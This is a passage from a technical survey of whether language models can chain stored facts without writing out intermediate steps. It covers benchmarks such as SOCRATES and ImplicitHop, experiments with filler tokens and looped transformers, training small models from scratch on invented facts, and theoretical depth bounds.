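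Even when a model answered correctly, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in only 46% to 75% of cases. The method certainly misses some bridge entities, but in other cases the model may have reached the answer without using one.

Longer chains give more reason to suspect that a model does not always reach its answer by looking up each fact in turn. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. The entities appeared in the expected order on two-hop questions, but on four-hop questions Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last position around layer 4, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject (between layers 5 and 6). An answer that appears before the first lookup has finished can hardly have come from the chain. The researchers propose that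 the early layers recall many loosely related entities at once and that later attention layers select from them. Corrupting these early vectors made the right answer less probable, especially in the weaker model and on longer chains.

### Right answers without a chain

Text about "Imagine" is quite likely to mention Yoko Ono, so a model could learn to connect the two directly, without using Lennon as the intermediate step. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by removing parts of the prompt. They dropped the question if a model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is". This catches popular guesses and some direct associations, but a model could still have an association that these wordings don't trigger.

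*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) examines the training text itself. One example is a prompt about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that year's Games. But a model will have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together many times, and "United States" is a good guess for any prompt that ends in "the country of". With either shortcut, a model can answer correctly without using the year 1984.

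They built a test set, SOCRATES, to exclude both. First they chose pairs of relations where each fact is well known but people rarely write about the two together, such as a person's birth year and that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. Then they discarded every question whose subject and answer appeared, under any of their names, in the same document. Since most developers don't publish their training data, they searched a substitute collection of about 4.8 billion documents. For each model, they also dropped questions that it answered correctly with the subject missing ("In the year the person was born ..."), and responses in which it wrote out the bridge entity. The score, which they call latent composability, is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knows both facts.

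Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 8.4% and 7.6% overall, but their scores varied greatly with the kind of bridge entity. They scored 83% and 85% when the bridge was a country, and only 7% and 6% when it was a year. Of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES, 6,975 go through a year and only 166 through a country, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on the year questions. With a different mix, the same models could have scored 50%. The researchers suspect that models do better with countries because training text often presents facts about a country together or already combined. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they also found that a readable vector for the bridge entity formed more often for countries than for years.

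Shortcuts can raise scores a great deal. On unfiltered questions with almost the same mix of relations, the average score was about three times as high. The researchers also checked Compositional Celebrities, a test set by Press and colleagues, against a single public collection of training text. For 85% of its questions, the subject and the answer appeared together at least once. The early measurements therefore probably understated the compositionality gap. The 20 chains at the start of this section have the same problem. For example, one goes from the Eiffel Tower via France to Paris, which requires little or no chaining.

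Still, some chaining happens without shortcuts. The developers of OLMo 7B published all its training text in order, so Yang and colleagues could choose questions whose subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 such questions for which the model learned both facts, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those 13 cases, it had learned the individual facts before the combination.

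Larger models were only slightly better. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), which reviews this work, places the bottleneck at the second hop, because larger models show stronger signs of having resolved the first hop but barely improve on the second. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) also reports that latent two-hop reasoning appears late. In its experiments with birth years, only transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50%, and most other models stayed near chance.

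### Newer models that answer at once

By the end of 2024, models seemed able to chain facts silently only in favourable cases, but newer models can do so more widely. A test from January 2026 used questions whose intermediate answer is a number, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Other questions used the number to select a US state by its order of joining the union, or the winner of an award in a given year. Three-hop questions also asked for a further fact, such as the state's motto or the winner's year of birth. The questions were hard to guess, since always giving the most common answer would have scored less than 5%. They were also a fair test of chaining, because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly.

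The models had to answer immediately. In one version of the test, the prompt included filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) between the question and the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, even though it is newer.

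Filler tokens give a model extra computation, as the repeated "Let me think." did for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't add layers, so the longest possible sequence of steps inside the network stays the same. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, earlier experiments had found no benefit from filler tokens in models released before 2024, whereas Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on a set of mathematics problems.

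The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. To get immediate answers, the tester supplied 20 example questions answered without reasoning and wrote the beginning of the model's response. Any response that came back with reasoning counted as wrong. If the service sometimes let the model reason without reporting it, the scores would be too high. The tester put the chance of a large overestimate from this at a little under 10%. The poor results on four hops are some evidence against hidden reasoning, since a model that wrote out its steps should have been able to answer those questions too. The unusual set-up may also have lowered the scores. All the questions came from a small number of templates, and the choice of facts affected the results. When the tester kept only the better-known kinds of fact, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two hops, but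 Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%.

A companion experiment shows that current models can recall several facts in parallel fairly well but have much more trouble when one lookup depends on the result of another. When asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 86%. These questions also need two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can do both at once. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7% for Opus 4.5.

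The strongest results so far are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani gave 24 prompts to Astra and to its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions to answer on the first token. One question starts at a city and asks for the longest river that runs through it, then the national capital farthest downstream, the inventor after whom that capital's airport is named, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally the element with that atomic number. Subramani also asked shorter versions, which started further along the chain:

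| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's city of birth | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

The first version has six steps and the last has three. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. These results are informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per prompt and no systematic check for shortcuts, so Astra may well have skipped some of the steps. But the questions were new, so it can't have memorized the answers, and OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens.

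One possible explanation resembles the back-patching experiment. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning that it sends its vectors through some of the same layers more than once, although OpenAI's researchers said they had limited how much it does so. Reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as extra ordinary layers would, as Sebastian Raschka points out. It could also give a vector that already encodes the bridge entity another pass through layers that hold facts about that entity. Subramani leans towards this explanation, but OpenAI has attributed the improvement to a more intelligent model and not to recurrence. Comparing Astra with Sol can't show whether recurrence is the cause, because the two models presumably differ in many other ways.

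### The same chain from memory and from the prompt

A model that fails on a chain may be bad at chaining in general, or only at chaining facts that it has to recall. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities separately. They sampled chains of one to six hops between popular entities in Wikidata, using 30 relations that have a single object, such as a film's director or a person's year of birth. They removed chains with a direct Wikidata link between entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. Each model answered the questions with reasoning switched off. When the model had to recall the facts from memory, they used only chains for which it had correctly answered a separate question about each fact.

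The large open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions from memory. None exceeded 12% on questions with four or more hops. In another condition, the prompt stated the facts, mixed in 16 decoy chains, and replaced real names with invented ones so that the models couldn't rely on memory. All three models then correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. On longer chains, Kimi fell from 81% at four hops to 29% at six, and the other two models dropped to chance.

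So these models can chain a few facts if they can read them in the prompt. In the January test, Opus 4.5 also did well when the prompt contained complete lookup tables and repeated both the question and the tables. It got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. This is likely because a fact in the prompt has its own position in the text, where attention in many layers can find the matching name and copy what follows it. A fact in the weights is available only in the layers that have the right components.

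The models answered 36% to 71% of the six-hop questions when the prompt contained the real names, which let them use both the text and their memory. They answered 4% to 29% from the prompt alone and 2% to 6% from memory alone.

Models cannot reliably run joins on everything that fits in a prompt. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues gave them a random network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of connections. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. When asked for all the nodes two steps away, they produced the correct set at most 12% of the time. Each step in the Wikidata chains has one correct continuation, whereas a node in the network has about three neighbours on average, and some paths lead back to nodes the model has to exclude. A SPARQL query needs hardly any change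 to handle this, because it can carry several rows forward.

The scores from memory may also be somewhat too high. Detkov and colleagues looked for direct links in Wikidata but, unlike Yang and colleagues, didn't check whether the two ends of a chain appear together in ordinary text. A film and its director's birth year, for example, can easily appear on the same web page. Liu and colleagues' results on MQuAKE, an older test set, show why such filters matter. Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 41% of the four-hop questions for which it knew every fact. A small model from 2024 is very unlikely to be three times as good at four-hop chaining as the much larger models in *ImplicitHop*. The two tests differ in several ways, but shortcuts probably explain much of the gap.

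All these results concern facts from pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that facts learned separately in later fine-tuning are much harder for a model to chain without written steps. Edited facts have a similar weakness. After an edit changes who the president is, a model may be able to name the new president but not the new president's spouse, even if it knows whom that person married.

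### Writing out the steps

Most people don't need a model to answer on its first token. If it can first write that the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, his name enters the network at the first layer, and the second lookup can use every layer. Chain of thought has the same benefit as back-patching, but nobody has to guess which pair of layers to move a vector between.

Writing out the intermediate steps closes nearly the whole gap for chains of known facts. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 7.6% without written steps to 92.8% with them, and no longer depended much on whether the bridge was a country or a year. Increasing model size also improved accuracy far more when models could write out the steps. In the January test, Opus 4.5 with reasoning answered 96.8% of questions correctly overall and more than 95% at every chain length, including the four-hop questions on which no model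 had done appreciably better than chance without it.

The remaining problems are easier to see in smaller models. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 390 questions about historical dates. A question's "depth" is the number of facts that the model has to combine, but unlike in the chained lookups discussed so far, each date can be recalled independently. At depth 4, a model might have to order the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. Yu and colleagues counted a question only if the model had given each date consistently across several wordings and answered each part correctly on its own. The prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning.

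Three models knew the single facts almost equally well (88% to 90%), but their failure rates on simple comparisons of two events were 0% for Qwen3-8B, 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for DeepHermes-3. At depth 8, every model with enough valid questions failed on at least 75% of them. The researchers attributed 28% of the 251 failures they examined to scoring or formatting. A four-sentence answer also leaves little room to recall and compare eight dates.

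When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B think for up to 16,000 tokens, it corrected 70% to 75% of its earlier failures. Its failure rate had previously risen from 57% at depth 4 to 92% at depth 8, but with long reasoning it stayed between 19% and 29%. The samples are small, with only 32 earlier failures to correct, but the type of question seems to matter. With long reasoning, the model failed on only 4% of the questions that asked it to put events in order, but still failed on 53% of those that asked which events came after a given one, a task that looks no harder. A database would sort or filter the dates equally reliably.

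Training also helps, but mainly with questions of the length the model practises on. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions of depth 2 and 4 using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Failures fell from 70% to 25% at depth 4, but only from 81% to 74% at depth 8. Failures at depth 8 fell to 36% in a version that was trained more intensively and also practised at that depth. Training the model to imitate written-out reasoning raised failures at depth 4 from 70% to 77%. A model can evidently learn to produce text that looks like reasoning without getting better at combining facts.

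Written reasoning also takes time and computing power, since every extra token needs another pass through the network. The extra sentence is short for "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", but reasoning models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens where an indexed store needs two lookups. Some researchers therefore train models to take intermediate steps in a form that needs less computation. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes one such method, which was about as accurate as chain of thought on two-hop questions and faster. However, nobody can read these hidden steps. A written step lets a user check which birthplace the model used for Merkel, much as one can inspect the records behind a query result.

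Chain of thought can't supply facts that the model lacks, and this is the main source of error in ordinary use. Nearly all the scores in this section count only chains whose individual facts the model gets right, but nobody filters users' questions this way. If a model gets nine out of ten single facts right and its errors are independent, it will complete a three-hop chain correctly only about 73% of the time, however carefully it writes out the steps. A knowledge base with one record in ten missing would lose the same share of three-hop answers, but the join would return no rows, so the user would know that something was missing. A model that recalls the wrong birthplace usually goes on to give the population of the wrong town.

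## Why chaining fails: models trained from scratch on invented facts

A model can't avoid chaining by memorizing the answer to every chained question, because the number of answers grows too fast with the number of hops. If every entity has 20 relations, a table of one-hop answers needs 20 entries per entity. Any of the 20 relations can follow any other, so two-hop answers take 20 × 20 = 400 entries, and three-hop answers take 8,000. With $r$ relations and $k$ hops, the table has $r^k$ entries per entity.

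In a small world of 2,000 entities, naming one takes $\log_2 2000 \approx 11$ bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the 40,000 single facts would fit into about 220,000 parameters, while the 16 million three-hop answers would need about 88 million. A knowledge base avoids storing the three-hop answers by joining single facts. A model has to learn to do something similar, or it needs 20 times as many parameters for each extra hop.

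Outsiders can't easily tell which of these a commercial model does, because they don't know which facts its training text combined. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They decide which facts appear in chains during training and which appear only alone, so they know what the model could have memorized.

### Memorizing first, chaining later

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this work. Its invented world had 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 of the relations, each linking it to one randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 facts and about 800,000 two-hop chains. Every entity and relation was a single token, so a two-hop question consisted of three tokens, a starting entity and two relations. The model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer.

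Training included all 40,000 facts. The researchers set aside 5% of them as isolated facts, which never appeared in a training chain. They drew chains at random from the other 95%. The main run used 7.2 chains for each of these facts, or about 274,000 in total, a little over a third of the possible chains.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered more than 99% of the training questions correctly but at most 9.2% of new chains. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on new chains rose to almost 100%. Such late generalization, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking. The model had also learned each of the isolated facts, but even after 2 million steps it couldn't answer questions that chained two of them.

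The explanation for grokking is that chaining requires less storage than memorizing. To memorize the training set, the model has to store 40,000 facts and 274,000 chains, whereas chaining needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but training also included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. If this is right, more chains per fact and stronger weight decay should both speed up generalization. More chains per fact should do so by increasing the storage that memorizing requires. A larger world with the same number of chains per fact should make no difference. Wang and colleagues confirmed all of these predictions.

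They also used the logit lens, and swapped vectors between questions to see which swaps changed the answer, to work out how the trained model chains facts. The lower layers look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the vector at the position of the first relation encodes the bridge entity. The upper layers then combine it with the second relation to look up the second fact. A vector can't return to a lower layer, so the upper layers need their own copy of that fact. Nothing in training makes them store a copy of a fact that never appears as the second hop of a chain, which would explain why the model fails to chain the isolated facts.

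A second task, in which the model compared two entities (for example, by saying which was older), supports this account. The model again needed two facts, but neither lookup depended on the other, so the lower layers could do both at once from a single stored copy of the facts. This time the model generalized to isolated facts, though only after long training. Similarly, current commercial models add two recalled numbers far more reliably than they use one recalled fact to find another.

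The small model did one thing a join cannot. In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' values and gave only comparisons with other entities, so the model had to infer how two such entities compared. It was right 99.3% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models of early 2024, scored between 11% and 37% with the facts in their prompts, where guessing gives 33%. The small model had an advantage because it had trained at length on exactly these facts. Still, a query that joins stored values would have returned no rows, because the values were missing, and a database would need extra inference rules to answer.

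### Which hop has to appear in a chain

Wang and colleagues tested chains in which both facts were isolated, so their result doesn't show which hop causes the failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, rebuilt the same world and tested all four combinations:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| seen in training chains | seen in training chains | perfect after long training |
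| isolated | seen in training chains | improves, but later |
| seen in training chains | isolated | fails |
| isolated | isolated | fails |

Whether the model can answer a chained question depends on whether it saw the second fact used as the second half of a chain in training. For example, it could complete "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" even if it had seen "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" only as a separate fact. But it would fail if "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono" had never been the second half of a chain, however well it knew that fact.

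To find out why the model can answer chains whose first fact it has seen only in isolation, Zhang and colleagues took a chain from the training set and replaced the layer-5 vector for its bridge entity with a vector for the same entity from a different single fact. This is like replacing the Lennon vector produced by "the performer of Imagine" with the one produced by "the father of Julian Lennon". Early in training, the replacement usually spoiled the answer, so the model was representing the same entity differently depending on which fact had led to it. Later, replacements from facts seen in chains began to work, just as the model began to answer new chains of such facts. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later still, and accuracy on chains that start with an isolated fact rose with them. Random noise in the same place did spoil the answer, so the model was using the vector.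 Once every fact that leads to Lennon produces much the same vector, the upper layers can complete the chain from any of them.

The second hop is different because training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to retrieve them. Given "the spouse of John Lennon", the model processes Lennon's name at the first layer and produces a vector for Yoko Ono by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to turn that vector into the right output token. In a chain, the same layers receive a vector for Lennon and have to retrieve Ono themselves.

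Zhang and colleagues checked this by trying to predict the last layer's vector from an earlier layer's with a linear map, a single matrix multiplication. For single facts, the map from layer 5 was almost perfect, so the later layers had little left to do beyond a conversion. For two-hop questions it fitted much less well. This evidence is indirect, since a computation can look linear for other reasons, but a training experiment gives stronger support. The researchers trained only the upper layers of the finished model on the isolated facts, feeding them the internal vectors for a subject and a relation instead of the words. Accuracy on the chains that had failed rose substantially, even though the training included no new chains. The upper layers had lacked practice at looking up these particular facts from an internal vector.

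This fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the upper layers lack a copy of the fact. The newer experiments show why training on single facts doesn't create one.

### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers more than once, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly does. The layers that look up the first fact can then look up the second, so the model needs only one copy of each fact.

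Wang and colleagues had tried this in 2024 by giving the top four of their eight layers the same weights as the bottom four. The model learned to chain isolated facts, though much more slowly than other facts. Using the same arrangement, Zhang and colleagues' looped model answered 97% of chains with an isolated second fact and 84% of those with two isolated facts, where the ordinary model had failed. On natural-language questions made from Wikidata facts, the figures were 79% and 66%. A version built like Llama did somewhat worse.

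Zhang and colleagues compared the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity with the layer-1 vector for the same entity when its name appears in the question. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model. As expected, sharing the layers had pushed the model towards a single format for an entity, whether that entity was named in the question or inferred.

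However, looping doesn't guarantee any of this. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (November 2026), Zhang and Chen tested several designs in a world with two separate halves of 500 entities each. Training included all 10,000 facts from both halves but chains from only one. Questions about the other half chained two facts that had never appeared in a chain during training. A plain looped transformer never answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly, and an ordinary eight-layer transformer did no better.

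The number of training chains per fact may explain the conflict with the earlier results. Zhang and Chen used two, or four in a variant, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 and Wang and colleagues used 12.6 for their looped model. With only two or four chains per fact, a model may never have to make its internal vectors match the format of its inputs.

Zhang and Chen therefore built that format into the design. Between the two passes, their Baton models convert the network's own prediction of the bridge entity back into a token embedding, the vector the first layer would receive for that entity if the question named it. The second pass can then read it. This is close to writing "John Lennon" and reading it back, but the model generates no text. The best version, trained only to predict answers, reached 98% to 100% on chains of isolated facts in every run and stayed at or near that level.

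When Zhang and Chen changed this version to pass on the internal vector itself instead of the token embedding, accuracy never rose above about 3%, although the model still identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions. The model found the answer to the first hop but couldn't use it in that form.

Another version failed for a different reason. It fell from a peak of 85% to 29% on average. Its second pass could see the answer that the first pass had already found for a single fact. It could copy that answer, so training no longer exercised the lookup that chains require. When the researchers hid the answer from the second pass, the final average rose to 80%.

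### Training on every token

The Baton models achieved all these successes after training on answers alone. Language models learn to predict every token in their training text, including the words that lead up to an answer. When Zhang and Chen trained their best model on every token, its accuracy on chains of isolated facts peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. Final scores across the six runs ranged from 14% to 86%, all below the lowest final score from answer-only training, which was 96%.

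An obvious suspect is memorization. The words before an answer are partly unpredictable, since after "the mother of Ann's" a sentence could go on to her birthplace, her employer or any other relation. A model can reduce its error by learning which continuations its own training set happens to contain. Zhang and Chen had generated the text themselves, so they could measure this effect exactly. Let $q$ be the model's predicted distribution over the next token and $e_y$ the distribution that puts all the probability on the token that actually follows. The difference between them, which drives learning, splits into three parts:

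$$q - e_y = (q - p_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (p_{\mathrm{ref}} - p_{\mathrm{train}}) + (p_{\mathrm{train}} - e_y)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{train}}$ is how often each token comes next in the training set, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the best prediction by a model that treats all entities alike. The middle part pushes the model to fit the quirks of its training set. The last part is noise from seeing one example at a time.

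Removing the noise raised the final average from 49% to 73%. Also removing the pull towards the training set didn't help further, with an average of 58%, so memorization of this kind can't be the whole cause. The decline disappeared only when the researchers also stopped training the model to predict the other words in the chain sentences. Final scores were then 99% to 100%.

During the decline, the model still recalled each individual fact, and in nearly all runs it found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. Supplying the correct bridge entity raised accuracy by no more than 18 percentage points. The loss was in the second hop, and its mechanism is still unknown.

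This result comes from one sentence format and models with about 3.4 million parameters, so it doesn't prove that ordinary pretraining damages chaining in large models. But it does mean that experiments with answer-only training may overstate how well looped designs work.

### What each extra hop costs

The experiments described so far stop at two hops, but *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested up to four. The larger data set had 500 entities in five tiers of 100, with 20 relations leading from each entity to the next tier up. All questions started in the bottom tier, so there were 40,000 possible two-hop questions, 800,000 with three hops and 16 million with four. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from random weights on every token of the facts and of a sample of the questions, then tested it on questions it hadn't seen.

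| Hops | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 6.3% |

These thresholds are rough because the next smaller sample was half the size in both cases. Each extra hop took about ten times as many training questions, while the number of possible questions grew twentyfold. Since the model needed a smaller share of the answers with each hop, it was learning a procedure. But the amount of data still grew exponentially, and memorizing 2 million examples to learn one procedure is much less efficient than adding two lines to a query.

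The number of training examples needed grows with the number of ways to combine relations, not with the number of facts in a chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Training in stages also helped. A model trained on two-hop questions first, with three-hop and then four-hop questions added later, needed 100,000 four-hop examples instead of 2 million. Mixing all three kinds from the start helped much less. With gradual training, the early layers learned the first lookups before the later layers had to build on them.

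A model that performs one lookup after another also needs more layers for longer chains. Yao and colleagues swapped vectors between four-hop questions that differed in only one entity along the chain. Changing the entity from the first hop had the most effect in the first layer, changing the one from the second hop mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later hops depended on higher layers.

They also proved a lower bound on depth. For a transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads, $d$ hidden units and numbers of $p$ bits, there are sets of relations for which $k$ hops require

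$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The proof assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on the starting entity. The paper's abstract emphasises that the bound grows in proportion to the number of hops, but the constant is tiny. For a model with GPT-2's 768 hidden units and 12 heads, using 16-bit numbers, the bound requires only one layer per 1.2 million hops. The evidence that models need more depth in practice comes from the vector-swapping experiment rather than the theorem.

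### What theorems say about chaining

Other mathematical results on chaining concern facts given in the prompt. The best known is in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024). Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people ("the mother of John is Helen"), then the professions of $n$ people ("Helen is a doctor"), and asks for the profession of John's mother. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved that a single attention layer must get some of these questions wrong if the lists are long enough.

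The proof models the layer as a game with three players. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace can send "Helen". Faye doesn't know that the answer depends on Helen, so her message must cover everybody on her list, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits.

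An attention layer is in Faye's position. Its output at the end of the question is a weighted average over the prompt, and everything that Faye's part of the prompt adds to this average fits into $d + 1$ numbers for each of the $H$ heads. With $p$ bits per number, the layer can't answer every question correctly if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

For example, a layer with 12 heads that each output 64 numbers of 16 bits can pass on 12,480 bits. The theorem then applies to lists of about 1,220 people or more. With 2,000 people, the layer would get at least 14% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists.

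The theorem covers a single attention layer that must answer immediately from facts in a prompt. It doesn't apply to facts stored in the weights or, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, to transformers with two or more layers. They also point out that the first list plays almost no part in the proof. The same reasoning shows that the layer can't answer some one-hop questions, such as one asking for Einstein's birthplace after a long list of birthplaces, if the answer has to appear at the last token. So the obstacle is as much looking up one fact as chaining two. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the result to single layers of state-space models, an alternative to attention, so the weakness isn't limited to transformers.

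For deeper transformers, Peng and colleagues' result depends on a widely held conjecture about computer memory. If the conjecture is true, then with long enough prompts, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably decide whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one item to another.

Later that year, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a bound for several layers without any such conjecture. It applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual kind, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. Such a model with $L$ layers can't compose $L$ functions from a prompt of $n$ tokens if

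$$Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L}}$$

A small model with one more layer can do the task, and so can a small one-layer model that writes out its steps. This was the first proof not relying on unproven assumptions that chain of thought can make a task much easier for a transformer.

The bound is too weak, though, to limit real models. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, and a million tokens raised to that power is about 1.06. Even a toy transformer has a larger product of heads, dimensions and bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out any model that someone might build. It describes what happens as prompts grow without limit. Chen and colleagues have shown that depth and written steps matter in principle, but their result doesn't explain why today's models fail on chains of two or three facts. Training is the more likely explanation.

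### From invented facts to language models

Balesni and colleagues tested models closer to commercial chatbots than the small ones trained on three-token sentences. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented couples and birthplaces, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Each question came in 30 wordings. For 450 of the couples, training also included the chained question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), while for the other 243 it included only the single facts.

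All four models learned the facts and could chain them for the 243 couples if they wrote out the steps, but they stayed at chance level when they had to answer directly. The researchers then tried to help Llama by training first-hop facts only into its early layers and second-hop facts only into later ones, so that the lookups would happen in the right order. Neither this nor an extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally worked.

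Balesni and colleagues suspected that chaining fails because training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce Hay as an output, while the second lookup needs Hay as an input. The Baton experiment two years later makes this considerably more plausible, because a correct bridge entity was useless there in the wrong form. The fine-tuning data Balesni and colleagues used also did little to encourage chaining. It contained only 0.5 chains per fact among the 450 couples, compared with 7.2 in the experiments where small models learned to chain.

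The models did better when one of the two facts was real. For instance, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so even perfect chaining would probably not have scored much above 65%. The model cannot have memorized the answer, because no training text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator.

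Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and didn't explain it, but it matches the pattern in the small models. The new fact was always the first hop, where an isolated fact does little harm. The second hop was a real fact, which had probably appeared in many combinations in the pretraining text. In the experiment with invented couples, however, the second fact for the 243 test couples had never been part of a chain. If this reading is right, a model that has just learned an invented fact about Scala should be unable to use it as the second hop after a real first one. Balesni and colleagues didn't test this.

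Llama could also chain some invented facts if they had shared a document in fine-tuning or if the prompt contained them. But even with the facts in the prompt, chaining depends heavily on scale. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of web text. In six short sentences, the prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. It then asked for the birth year of one of the second three. When the prompt stated the answer directly, every model found it at least 99% of the time. With the extra hop, only the largest transformers rose above chance. They scored about 50%, against 33.3% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences.

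These were base models, which had been pretrained but had no later instruction or reasoning training. The much larger open models in *ImplicitHop* answered every two-hop question from the prompt, so the failure of an 8-billion-parameter model isn't a fixed limit of transformers. Allen-Zhu takes the failure as a reason to compare designs on synthetic tasks instead. An 8-billion-parameter run costs roughly $100,000, and if nearly all designs score close to chance, nobody can tell which is better at chaining. Synthetic tasks reveal such differences in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. This is a good argument, but synthetic results are weaker evidence of what a given design will learn from web text, because the synthetic training data contains far more practice at the skill than ordinary text may offer.

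The same difference in data limits what we can infer about large models from the small ones. Experiments on small models are good for establishing causes. If two facts differ only in that one appeared as a second hop in training, and only that one works in new chains, then the training data is responsible. The experiments also suggest that a large model will chain best through facts that its training text often combines with others, which would fit its much better scores when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. But we can't use them to predict a large model's scores, because real text has no clean division between isolated facts and the rest. A famous fact may appear in thousands of combinations and an obscure one in two or three, and nobody has counted these for a leading model. Large models also have many more layers, and they may hold several partial copies of a fact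 where a small model has one.

The invented worlds are also simpler than Wikidata. Each relation links an entity to exactly one object, so every chain has exactly one right answer, and none of these worlds can include a country with nine neighbours.

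## Listing every correct answer

Germany borders Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland. A knowledge base with all nine records returns them in a single query. A language model that completes "Germany shares a border with" has to divide a total probability of 1 among them. Even if it had stored all nine and gave them equal probability, each could get at most 1/9, or about 11%.

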